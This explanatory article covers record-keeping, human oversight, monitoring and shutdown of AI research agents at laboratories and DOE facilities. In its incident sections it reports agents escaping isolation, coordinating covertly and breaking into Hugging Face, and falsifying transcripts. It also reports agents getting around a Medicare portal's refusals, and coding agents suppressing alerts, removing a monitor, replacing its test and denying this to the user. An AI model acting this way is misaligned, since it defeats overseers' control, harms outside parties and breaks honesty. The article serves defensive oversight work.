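Reconstruction also depends on what people and agents happened to write down. Luthra and colleagues cite an attempt by Kalinin and colleagues that only partly recovered the reasons for decisions from microscope records. This favours recording the reasons when decisions are made.

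### Repeating a run, reproducing a result, establishing the truth

The records described so far support three kinds of check, and passing one does not guarantee passing the others. The first is to repeat the run with the same data, code and settings and see whether the output is the same. The second is to reproduce the result, which means that another group does its own analysis or experiment and sees whether it reaches the same finding. The third is to check whether the finding is true. A result can pass the first two checks and still be false, for example if both groups rely on the same badly calibrated detector.

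To repeat a run, others need more than the code. Many programs use random numbers, and reproducing them requires the seed, the number that started the sequence. Of the 24 research systems surveyed by Ding and colleagues, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Researchers often package their software in a container, which preserves the programs and their versions, but Alnasir points out that it does not identify the model's weights, the random seed or the choices made while the workflow ran.

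*ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, describes a study in which researchers had AI agents redo published astronomy analyses. In one case, they fixed 12 plausible versions of the calculation in advance. The versions gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years), and only one matched the published value of about 2.70. That version depended on a small correction that the original paper stated, but the agents did not recognise its importance until their analysis showed its effect. If an agent had tried only one version, a match would have shown little about whether it understood the method, and a mismatch would not have proved the paper wrong.

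*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. The lab uses computation, published data and machine learning to plan experiments and interpret their outcomes. Critics, including Leeman and colleagues (2024), questioned whether the X-ray diffraction patterns identified the compounds and whether the compounds were new.

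In 2026 the team published a correction in *Nature* (Szymanski and colleagues, *Author Correction*). After re-analysing the patterns by hand, it confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. It also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The team explained that "novel" was supposed to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials".

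Better records would have helped with some of this. The team could re-examine its successes because it still had the diffraction patterns. Yin and colleagues suggest linking a claim of novelty to the measurement, the rule for deciding what is new, and the reference set used for comparison. Readers in 2023 could then have seen that "novel" referred to the platform's own data. But the four inconclusive cases need a different kind of measurement, so no record could have settled them.

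### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Most agents use a model that runs on its provider's computers. The customer cannot keep a copy of the model, and the provider can update or withdraw it. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 26 June that Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public because of a US export-control directive. Until access was restored, outside researchers could not rerun an experiment that depended on the model.

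Losing the model makes an exact repeat impossible, but a partial one may still work if the harness saved the model's responses. A program can then feed them back in place of the model and rerun everything else. This tests whether the agent's choices, the code and the data lead to 4.2 mm, but not whether the model would make the same choices again. A laboratory that needs full repeats can use an open-weight model and store its files, but even then the processors may not give exactly the same output each time.

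Reproducing the result depends much less on the model. Another group can measure the film with a different agent or by hand, as long as it knows what the first group did. Research about agents themselves is the exception. The shares of decisions and corrections that Luthra and colleagues report describe a particular model in a particular harness, and small changes may matter. In their second session, the lead agent could hold less text at once, and the harness condensed its conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. In that session, 8% of all corrections came from the scientist catching other participants' errors, compared with 18% in each of the others. The researchers think the smaller capacity may be the reason. They could consider this explanation only because they had recorded the setting.

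Whether the structure changes at 4.2 mm does not depend on any model. But if a new measurement contradicts the claim, the group may want to know how the agent went wrong, and the model, which could have helped explain the error, is no longer available.

### How much is worth recording?

PROV-AGENT requires only one added line of code per tool, which suggests that software can do most of the recording. People need much longer to read the records. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers report spending more than a hundred hours analysing the logs behind two papers written by agents. They were studying how the agents behaved, which takes longer than checking a few claims, but no journal could spend even a fraction of that time on every submission.

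There is reasonable evidence that access to the underlying work improves review. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, in Times Higher Education, reports on 936 studies that agents carried out over 12 weeks. In a journal set up by one of the laboratories, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers missed when they saw only the text. Nobody seems to have measured whether detailed claim records save reviewers time compared with ordinary logs and files. Yin and colleagues propose an experiment to test this, and accept that their format is useful only if it makes review easier.

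They also suggest recording in tiers, which seems sensible for now. For the weekend experiment, the harness would automatically give every scan, program and table an identifier and a hash, and would log each abandoned analysis. The scientist would then check full evidence records for the few claims intended for publication. Abandoned analyses belong in the automatic tier because logging them at the time takes almost no effort, and nobody can recover them later from the finished paper. Fields will have to set their own thresholds for what deserves an identifier, and in regulated drug research the law already requires many of the records.

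Confidentiality limits what outsiders can check, even when the records are thorough. Luthra and colleagues published their definitions, the prompts for the audit and an edited excerpt of its results, but release the full audit data only on request and subject to the facility's security policy. Yin and colleagues would let a laboratory hide the content of an entry as long as the entry stays visible, so that a reviewer can tell private evidence from missing evidence.

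## Can people supervise agents and stop them in time?

While the film-mapper is still working on Saturday night, people can prevent harm only by approving its actions in advance, watching it closely enough to step in, or shutting it down. Good records let the laboratory review the run on Monday, but that review mostly protects the next experiment.

| Form of oversight | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
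|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | One action that looks wrong on its face, such as deleting another group's files | Harm that builds up through many reasonable-looking actions, and anything that bypasses the approval step |
| Monitoring during the run | Suspicious patterns across many actions | Activity outside the monitor's view, and damage that is complete within seconds |
| Review afterwards | Repeated faults, and errors that show only in the results | Rare events, if reviewers read only a sample |
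| Shutdown | Nothing by itself, since somebody or something must first notice a problem | Jobs, credentials and other agents that the stop command does not reach |

### Why more approval requests can mean less oversight

The simplest safeguard is a harness that asks a person to approve every action. NIST warns against relying on this too heavily, and compares the risk to a known attack on logins. Many companies ask employees to confirm each login by tapping a notification on their phone. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger the notification repeatedly until the employee taps "approve". An agent that keeps interrupting its user can have the same effect without an attacker, because the user learns that clicking "allow" lets work resume and stops reading the requests.

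If the film-mapper made 2,000 approval requests over the weekend and the scientist spent 15 seconds on each, reviewing them would take more than eight hours. If the scientist got tired and clicked through them without checking, the log would misleadingly show that a person had authorised replacing all two hundred files. NIST is concerned that approval then undermines the accountability it was meant to provide.

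NIST bases its argument on an analogy with logins and gives no figures for how people respond to agents' requests. A high approval rate would not prove its point, because most requests from a properly working agent deserve approval. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be more useful. An organisation could measure this by mixing in test requests that break the rules but have no real effect, then counting how many its staff approve.

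Even an attentive reviewer can miss a problem that is spread over many steps. OpenAI argues that checking single actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days. It describes a model that spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox to submit code to a public site. Earlier models had given up. A reviewer approving each step separately might have seen little wrong with most of them.

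### Asking less often

One alternative is to require approval only for riskier actions. The harness could allow everything the weekend policy permits, but hold any job above the computing limit until the scientist approved it. Replacing another group's file would need that group's approval, because the scientist has no authority to allow it. If the scientist received only three requests in a weekend, they might well read them all.

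Risk depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. If the dataset's server keeps old versions of every file, someone can reverse a mistaken replacement in a few minutes, so replacing a file may not need approval. According to the software company TinyFish, security agencies from the United States and four allied countries advised organisations in May 2026 to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency when they deploy agents.

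NIST also mentions "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves in advance. The scientist would read and approve one plan on Friday evening, and the harness would prompt the scientist again only if the agent departed from it. A plan to "analyse the film" would permit almost anything, so the plan needs checkable limits like those in the weekend policy. Even then, exploratory work may depart from the plan often enough to bring the interruptions back.

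A third approach uses another model to monitor the agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and refers doubtful cases to a person. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes one such system, which has reviewed tens of millions of interactions with OpenAI's internal coding agents, far more than people could read.

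Monitors can also produce too many alerts. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 break the rules. A monitor that catches 90 of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate actions would send staff 1,089 alerts, and only about one in twelve would be real. Staff might start to dismiss alerts as readily as users click "allow". The organisation can reserve urgent alerts for the most serious cases, but it will then respond more slowly to the others.

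Some monitors depend on a model's written reasoning, which may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's documentation reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. An organisation may therefore need to retest a monitor that worked on one model before using it on the next.

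### How many actions must a reviewer read?

Reviewers can check a random sample of actions after the event. If one action in 1,000 breaks the rules, each action they pick has a 0.999 chance of being legitimate. The chance that all *n* actions in the sample are legitimate is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, that figure has to fall to 5%:

```
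0.999^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995
```

The reviewer therefore needs to read about 3,000 actions, which would take 50 hours at one minute per action. For other rare events, the number of actions needed is approximately 3 divided by the event's rate.

This calculation assumes that the log is complete, and that the reviewer picks actions at random from a much larger number and recognises every violation. A reviewer who recognises only half of the violations has to read about 6,000 actions. If the film-mapper took only 2,000 actions in all and two of them broke the rules, a reviewer who recognises every violation would have to read about 1,550.

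The chance of finding a violation also depends on how the reviewer samples. People often read whole runs, since a single action may make no sense without its context. Suppose all 100 violations occurred in one of 100 runs, each with 1,000 actions. Reading three runs chosen at random also covers 3,000 actions, but the chance of picking the bad run is only 3%.

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often agents break the rules, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous action. If only one action in 100,000 was harmful, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 3% chance of including it. Reviewers could instead read every deletion and every request blocked by a control, then sample the rest at random to look for kinds of harm they had not expected.

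### Stopping an agent and everything it started

If a colleague notices the overwritten files on Saturday night, closing the film-mapper's program may not be enough. The analysis agent may keep working, jobs may be waiting at the supercomputer, and a script may still have a valid token. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop said that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services, and that containment should also cover the agent's permissions and credentials.

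The colleague could stop the work in this order:

1. Tell the policy decision point to refuse every request from the film-mapper and from any agent acting for it.
2. Revoke their credentials, including any refresh tokens.
3. Hold or cancel their jobs at the supercomputer.
4. Suspend the programs and save their state, so that investigators can examine it.

The first step takes effect quickly at every service that consults the decision point. It does not affect jobs that are already running, so the third step is also necessary. The colleague also needs permission to do all this without waking the scientist.

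Stopping an agent can also waste beam time or leave a dataset half-written, and it is hard to weigh these harms for the first time during an incident. In slides for the same workshop, Saul (2026), who leads the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, recommends deciding beforehand what an organisation can isolate without breaking its operations, and what harm doing nothing would cause.

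Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For example, an agent that overwrote one file a second would overwrite two hundred files in under four minutes. A person might be able to limit the damage in a longer incident, but only automatic controls could stop this one before it finished.

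### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, of which about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

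The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
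| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI's detection tools produced a relevant alert 22 days before the company began to stop the evaluations. People investigated it, found the message board and judged that the work could continue. The leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. A clear rule about when to stop might have corrected the judgment to continue, but more alerts would not have.

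OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff must now pause if they are unsure, whereas in June the evaluation kept running. The company is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the alert.

A second control, monitors that read models' reasoning, was missing from these evaluations, although OpenAI already used it on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

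An agent can also mistake another agent's message for approval. In one exchange between the agents, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because this was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. A harness should therefore accept approval only from a person it has authenticated.

OpenAI took longer to complete the shutdown than to stop the evaluations. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. It is now building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task.

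METR's findings also matter for review after an incident, because agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR did not examine how the company had responded, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

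METR has since called for deeper independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether training reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its findings could improve later safeguards, but an organisation dealing with an intrusion needs the basic facts much sooner.

### The Medicare portal and the disabled monitors

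In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal repeatedly refused the agent access to some information before the agent found a way around the refusals. The government called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

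*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) traces the delays in reporting the breach, using documents released by the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed the agency that runs the portal four weeks later. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, and staff read it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

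Later review found this incident, but far too late to limit it. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and nothing on OpenAI's side stopped it in time. The portal's operator also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would look into why. The long delay in notification was a separate failure that better monitoring alone would not have fixed. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it only once a day, so even a prompt email might not have been read right away.

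Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary coding work in October. A researcher had told the first agent not to post messages while it searched the company's chat system. The agent initially decided that safety alerts were exempt from this instruction, then reversed itself and had a sub-agent suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

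The second agent had an instruction never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to a sub-agent, it told the sub-agent only to keep the monitoring "as appropriate", and the two agents then removed the monitor to match a reference version of the code. They also replaced the test that would have shown it was missing. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent denied it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the incidents occurred on 3 and 6 October and that OpenAI disclosed them on 20 October. No automatic control stopped either run, and OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating. In both, the fault was that the agents could change the systems meant to monitor them. A prohibition written in a prompt was lost when passed from one agent to another, so it should have been enforced by withholding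 the permission from both agents.

OpenAI already required an automated reviewer for its internal coding agents and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. It has now specifically instructed the reviewer to protect monitoring. It also plans to require evidence that monitoring works for each category of agent work, and to automatically stop any work that doesn't meet this requirement. The company has not found a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one possibility is "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents went too far in trying to finish their tasks. OpenAI is also testing whether its models have a specific tendency to evade monitoring. Putting the monitor where agents can't access it would help in either case.

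### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the document builds on NIST's existing incident response guide and covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

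The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implied limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that keep them under human oversight. According to the National Law Review, an ordinary cybersecurity incident has a computer system as its target, whereas a control incident has the AI system as its source. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was. A "control near-miss" is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

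"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Overwriting the two hundred files would probably count as a control incident if the film-mapper did it on its own initiative to tidy the dataset, but would not count if a sentence planted in another group's notes caused it. In both cases, the laboratory would need to stop the agent before knowing why it had overwritten the files.

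Several practices address weaknesses that the year's incidents exposed:

| Area | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Restrict access, rehearse the response, and start only if senior leaders accept the assessed risk |
| Monitoring | Watch the model, harness, machine and network, keep agents away from the monitors, and try to defeat the monitors in tests |
| Shutdown | Automatically stop the affected agent runs, pause similar agents and revoke the credentials they used |
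| Evidence | Preserve models, environments, logs and refused tool calls as far as the investigation requires |
| Restart | Rebuild from versions known to be sound, and confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown all work |
| Reporting | Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, meet legal duties, and share further details voluntarily with NIST and the NSA |

The Vanguard USA reports that organisations should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Such a policy could have mattered on 3 October, when the first agent suppressed the alerts after the monitor stalled. The agencies also want people to verify key facts in the evidence and want models from a different family to cross-check them. Using a different family reduces the chance that the investigating model shares the faults of the one under investigation.

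Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the improved controls would have caught it, for example by replaying the agents' actions. They should also search for new weaknesses, because a replay only tests the fix for a known one. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after finding the compromised service, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. A replay might not have prevented this, because the agents exploited a different weakness the second time.

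For incidents during training, the agencies recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. Penalties can make it harder to detect by teaching a model to hide its intentions, as they did in OpenAI's 2025 study of cheating.

### Do the practices help the organisations affected?

In a TechRadar opinion piece, an executive at Mitiga objects that the document offers little to those affected by agents' actions. Four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, while the executive counts more than 80. About half reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. In one case, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days.

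The piece points out that the definition leaves out prompt injection, a likely cause of trouble for companies that use agents, and that the recommended monitoring does not explicitly include logins and access tokens, through which an agent acts in a customer's systems. It adds that the agencies tell the AI developer to revoke only credentials under its own control, which leaves the affected organisation to find and cancel the rest. It recommends that companies give every supplier of agents a contact for urgent notices, search for anything an agent left behind, and check that their own monitors would catch the same sequence before they let the agent back in.

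Mitiga sells security services to such companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Medicare case supports much of it. OpenAI, the developer, failed to give notice quickly, but there were also problems on the receiving side, where the breach went unnoticed and staff checked the inbox once a day. The objection is stronger where a company's own agent misuses access the company gave it than where an outside agent breaks in, because the victim of a break-in can treat it as an ordinary intrusion and follow existing guidance. The agencies say their practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, but they wrote them around training and testing.

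NIST may partly fill this gap when it updates its general incident response guide. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part on cyberattacks involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The second part could apply to the film-mapper even if no attacker was involved and every credential it used was valid.

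## What rules do agents meet at US national laboratories?

The incident practices of October 2026 are voluntary, so the rules for an agent at a US national laboratory come mainly from the Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the laboratories, and from the facility where the agent runs.

### The Genesis Mission order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025, launching the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme to speed up research with AI. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The order directs the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, AI models, scientific data and experimental equipment.

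The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) mentions AI agents twice. The mission is to create agents that test hypotheses and automate research, and the platform is to include agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows. Both passages describe what agents should achieve without limiting what they may do. Other parts of the order cover security and records but leave the main questions about agents open.

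| Subject | What the order requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | DOE must identify an initial set of data and models within 120 days, including provenance tracking | Whether anyone must record what an agent did or why |
| Cybersecurity | The platform must meet federal cybersecurity standards and rules on classified information and supply chains | How those standards apply to a program that chooses its own steps |
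| Outside users | DOE must set up procedures for the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" | Whether an agent counts as a user or needs its own identity |
| Partners | DOE must develop standard agreements, intellectual property policies, and uniform security standards for non-federal collaborators | Whether partners must log their agents' actions or be able to stop them |
| Robotic laboratories | DOE must review them within 240 days, including the technical and operational standards they need | Which actions need a person's approval |
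| Annual reports | DOE must report on the platform, its users, research results and partnerships | Whether to report incidents that agents cause |

The provenance clause covers the data and models that DOE brings into the programme, so it could help a scientist find out where a dataset came from. It does not require a record of an agent's prompts and choices, such as the one PROV-AGENT keeps. Similarly, DOE could vet the scientist thoroughly under the vetting clause and still know nothing about the film-mapper or the analysis agent it starts.

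Executive orders seldom include this much technical detail, and DOE can fill the gaps through its own rules and agreements. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so outsiders cannot use it to make DOE fill those gaps. For example, a research group that lost files to an agent could not rely on the order in court.

### The programme after one year

The gaps matter more as more institutions join. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a first-year total of 297 projects. The October announcement added 12 second-phase awards, worth a combined $159 million, and six smaller first-phase projects.

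FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the 278 awards announced in July went to teams from 342 institutions. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* quotes Darío Gil, the Department of Energy (DOE) under secretary who leads the mission, as citing "more than 70 institutions", over 5,000 proposals, and $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners. The two institution counts probably measure different things, but neither article explains the difference. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* reports that the department has also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

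### The American Science Cloud

The American Science Cloud is a central part of the Genesis platform. It connects models, data, workflows and computers at different DOE laboratories, so researchers do not have to deal with each laboratory separately.

The platform uses federated identity, meaning researchers log in through their own institution and the platform accepts that institution's confirmation of who they are. One login works for every service that has joined. FedScoop reports that setting this up was both an administrative and a technical challenge.

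Few people can use the platform so far. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* reports that the first funding round gives 342 organisations access. But according to the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, accounts are limited to first-phase Genesis teams approved to use the cloud's Model Access Gateway. The gateway provides AI models, tools for coordinating agents, data search and model evaluations.

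DOE's demonstration video showed a user choosing a model, generating a key and starting work. The login identifies the user, but if several agents share the key, the gateway may not be able to distinguish them. Users can also connect tools they built, so someone has to decide who checks those tools before other teams' agents call them.

Neither the FAQ nor the American Science Cloud's home page contains rules for agents, although the home page lists controlling instruments among the platform's uses. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes software for multi-agent workflows on both open and classified systems. Its *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes agents that act across supercomputers, experimental facilities and production sites.

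Whoever runs the work keeps at least some of the responsibility. In its description of Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model trained on the laboratories' work, Argonne National Laboratory writes that the responsible institution must still design and enforce controls.

### Are the Genesis Agent Skills advice or obligation?

In October 2026, DOE released the Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance for AI coding tools. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it, such as checking a program's safety. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) reports that the package covers AI safety, agent evaluation and monitoring, data governance and multi-agent systems. Ten laboratories contributed, according to Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific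 Research*.

The skills are advisory. Anyone can download them, and DOE invites users to adapt the workflows and contribute improvements. A laboratory or funder could require its researchers to use them, but they would still be a weak control, because a skill, like any other instruction to a model, is not an enforced limit.

### Working safeguards at the Advanced Photon Source

Argonne's Advanced Photon Source has published much more detailed rules. In September 2026, Du and colleagues drew on several working systems to describe how to run agents in production there. Their paper combines safeguards already in use at some instruments with recommendations the facility has not yet carried out.

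Some beamlines prevent agents from moving equipment during a scan by sending commands through the Bluesky Queue Server, a program that carries out one operation at a time. An agent can still read a motor's position during a scan, because reading happens in the background. The server refuses a command to move the motor, because that command needs the slot the scan is using. The server only controls commands sent through it, so an operator who moves the motor by hand, or a second program with its own connection, can still disturb the scan.

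Du and colleagues therefore recommend a shared lock that agents, scripts and people's control screens would all have to obtain before moving an instrument. The lock would record its holder, expire safely if the holder failed, and let an operator take back control immediately. They also suggest a gateway between agents and the control system that would let agents read selected channels but write only to those the job needs. A new model, prompt or script could not loosen this limit, because the gateway runs outside the agent's software.

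Limiting the tools an agent can see is another way to contain it. APEXA, an assistant for analysing X-ray diffraction data at the facility, divides 60 tools among five specialised agents. A simple program, not a model, routes each question to one of them. The agent that moves motors has no tools for overwriting files, so no instruction can make it use one.

Agents also work on the accelerator that supplies X-rays to every beamline. Its control system has a few million channels and no natural division into separate instruments, so a mistake could affect every experiment at once. The agents run on Osprey, a platform that several other accelerators also use. Most of the agents' work is read-only. One agent searched two years of archived data for the beam-position monitors that failed most often, so engineers could repair those first.

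Osprey checks any change an agent requests against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each. At the Advanced Photon Source, agents currently change settings only in well-defined measurement procedures, such as a magnet scan in the injector. Osprey cannot yet resolve conflicts between two agents that try to use the same part of the machine. Du and colleagues have not found this a practical problem so far, but they expect to need a solution as more agents run at once.

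### Approvals, memory and what is still missing

Du and colleagues recommend that the structured log include the state of the lock and any operator override of the agent. They also want a person to approve actions that change an instrument's state, may affect data on its computers or cannot be undone. Each approval should apply to one specific change, and the system should check immediately before acting that the approval is still valid. A record in the film-mapper's memory that the scientist allowed a similar change last month does not authorise a new one.

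Memory needs its own rules because a facility's agents may store lessons for later users. An agent that wrongly concluded that a detector needed recalibrating could pass the mistake on to dozens of experiments. Under the proposed rules, agents may suggest additions to shared memory, but experts must review and approve them, and the facility must be able to restore an earlier version. A claim that five agents repeat from one logbook entry counts as one piece of evidence. When somebody corrects the entry, the memories that depend on it need another review.

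Much of the shared infrastructure that Du and colleagues' design needs is missing. The design relies on a central hub where any agent could find approved tools and skills, but the hub "does not yet exist". The planned catalogue would link to a fixed version of each tool, and an administrator would have to approve any replacement. A service to collect logs from across the facility in one format is also only planned, although Du and colleagues point to one software package as a start. They list what a facility-wide system should measure, such as correct diagnoses and the effort operators spend, but have no results from such a system.

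Their experience supports one of the main recommendations. They have repeatedly replaced models and harnesses without changing the code that controls the instruments. Limits in that code therefore stay in force when a laboratory switches models, which may happen several times a year.

### An agent that works as its user

PegasusAI Studio gives agents access to shared research computers very differently. It is a university project funded by the National Science Foundation, not a national laboratory system, but it also serves users from many institutions. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pegasus AI Studio* that each user logs in through a home institution and gets a separate working environment. Every program there, including any agent, runs under the user's identity, so the scheduler and its audit trail show any job the agent submits as a job from that user.

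When an agent runs under its user's identity, there is no shared account, the agent never has more rights than the user, and a computing centre can apply the controls it already has. But nobody can tell the film-mapper's jobs from the scientist's using the scheduler's records alone, and the agent starts with all of the user's rights on the shared computers.

Studio relies partly on approvals to make up for this. Thareja and colleagues define three levels of autonomy:

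- **Assist:** the agent proposes changes and the user makes them.
- **Approve:** the agent makes changes itself but asks first about riskier ones.
- **Autopilot:** the agent acts without asking.

The default is "approve". The agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders, but it must ask before it writes anywhere else or submits a workflow. Without the rule about other folders, an agent could edit the settings that determine when it has to ask. The developers have not moved any kind of action to autopilot, and they are collecting records of failures and repairs to learn which kinds might be safe to move.

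In one case, an agent repaired a workflow that reconstructs the Event Horizon Telescope's images of a black hole. After two runs failed, the agent traced the failures to missing software packages, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. The third run completed all 55 jobs, less than an hour after the first failure. The developers chose this case, and so far they and their collaborators have been Studio's main users. The case shows that the approval process can work without slowing a repair much, but a less experienced user might approve requests without understanding them.

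Studio always records how much each user's agents do, but it keeps prompts, replies and the details of tool calls only if the user agrees. This protects unpublished research. If the user hasn't agreed, however, investigators might find the job that overwrote two hundred files and have no central record of the conversation that led to it.

### A list of workflows that agents may run

Staff at Jefferson Lab in Virginia have proposed tighter limits for GlueX, a nuclear physics experiment. In *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data*, Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) argue that a script is not scientifically trustworthy just because it exists or is often copied. They want the laboratory to register the workflows that agents may run. Each workflow would have an owner with scientific authority over it, a fixed version, defined inputs and outputs, limits on its settings, and a specified provenance record.

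An agent could search widely for data and documents that its user is allowed to see. It could also ask to run a registered workflow or propose a correction to a record. It could not approve a calibration, publish a dataset for the collaboration, change access rules or delete managed data. Its credential for making changes would be short-lived and name the person and the agent. A person would have to confirm any important change separately, and the confirmation would apply only to the exact change proposed.

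Panta and colleagues propose recording which data, versions and search results the agent received, who it acted for, and which tools and policies were in force. They consider full prompts unnecessary and sometimes undesirable. Their record should be enough to check a result against its inputs, but it might not be enough to investigate a prompt injection, where the exact text matters.

Nobody has built the registry, and the laboratory has more basic work to do first. Panta and colleagues assessed GlueX's data against 15 widely used principles for making data easy to find and reuse, and found that it fully met none of them. Its data files have no permanent identifiers, so people need to know which folder to look in. The system for requesting simulations accepts commands typed into a free-text comment field, which is hard to reconcile with fixed limits on settings. Another programme at the laboratory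 already uses a catalogue that gives data permanent identifiers, and staff are extending it to GlueX.

### What is binding, and what depends on the facility?

The Genesis order binds DOE officials. Existing rules on classified information, export control, privacy and cybersecurity apply whether a person or an agent handles the data. Jefferson Lab's experiments must also follow DOE's requirements for managing scientific information and research data, which DOE updated in 2026. These rules protect data and computers, but they do not specify when an agent must ask for approval or how a log should identify it.

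The answers to those questions are mostly local. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* reports that AI-generated code there must pass rigorous testing and expert review before researchers add it to scientific applications. Zero-trust designs for supercomputers, such as AEGIS, are still research systems. The three designs described above differ on almost every point:

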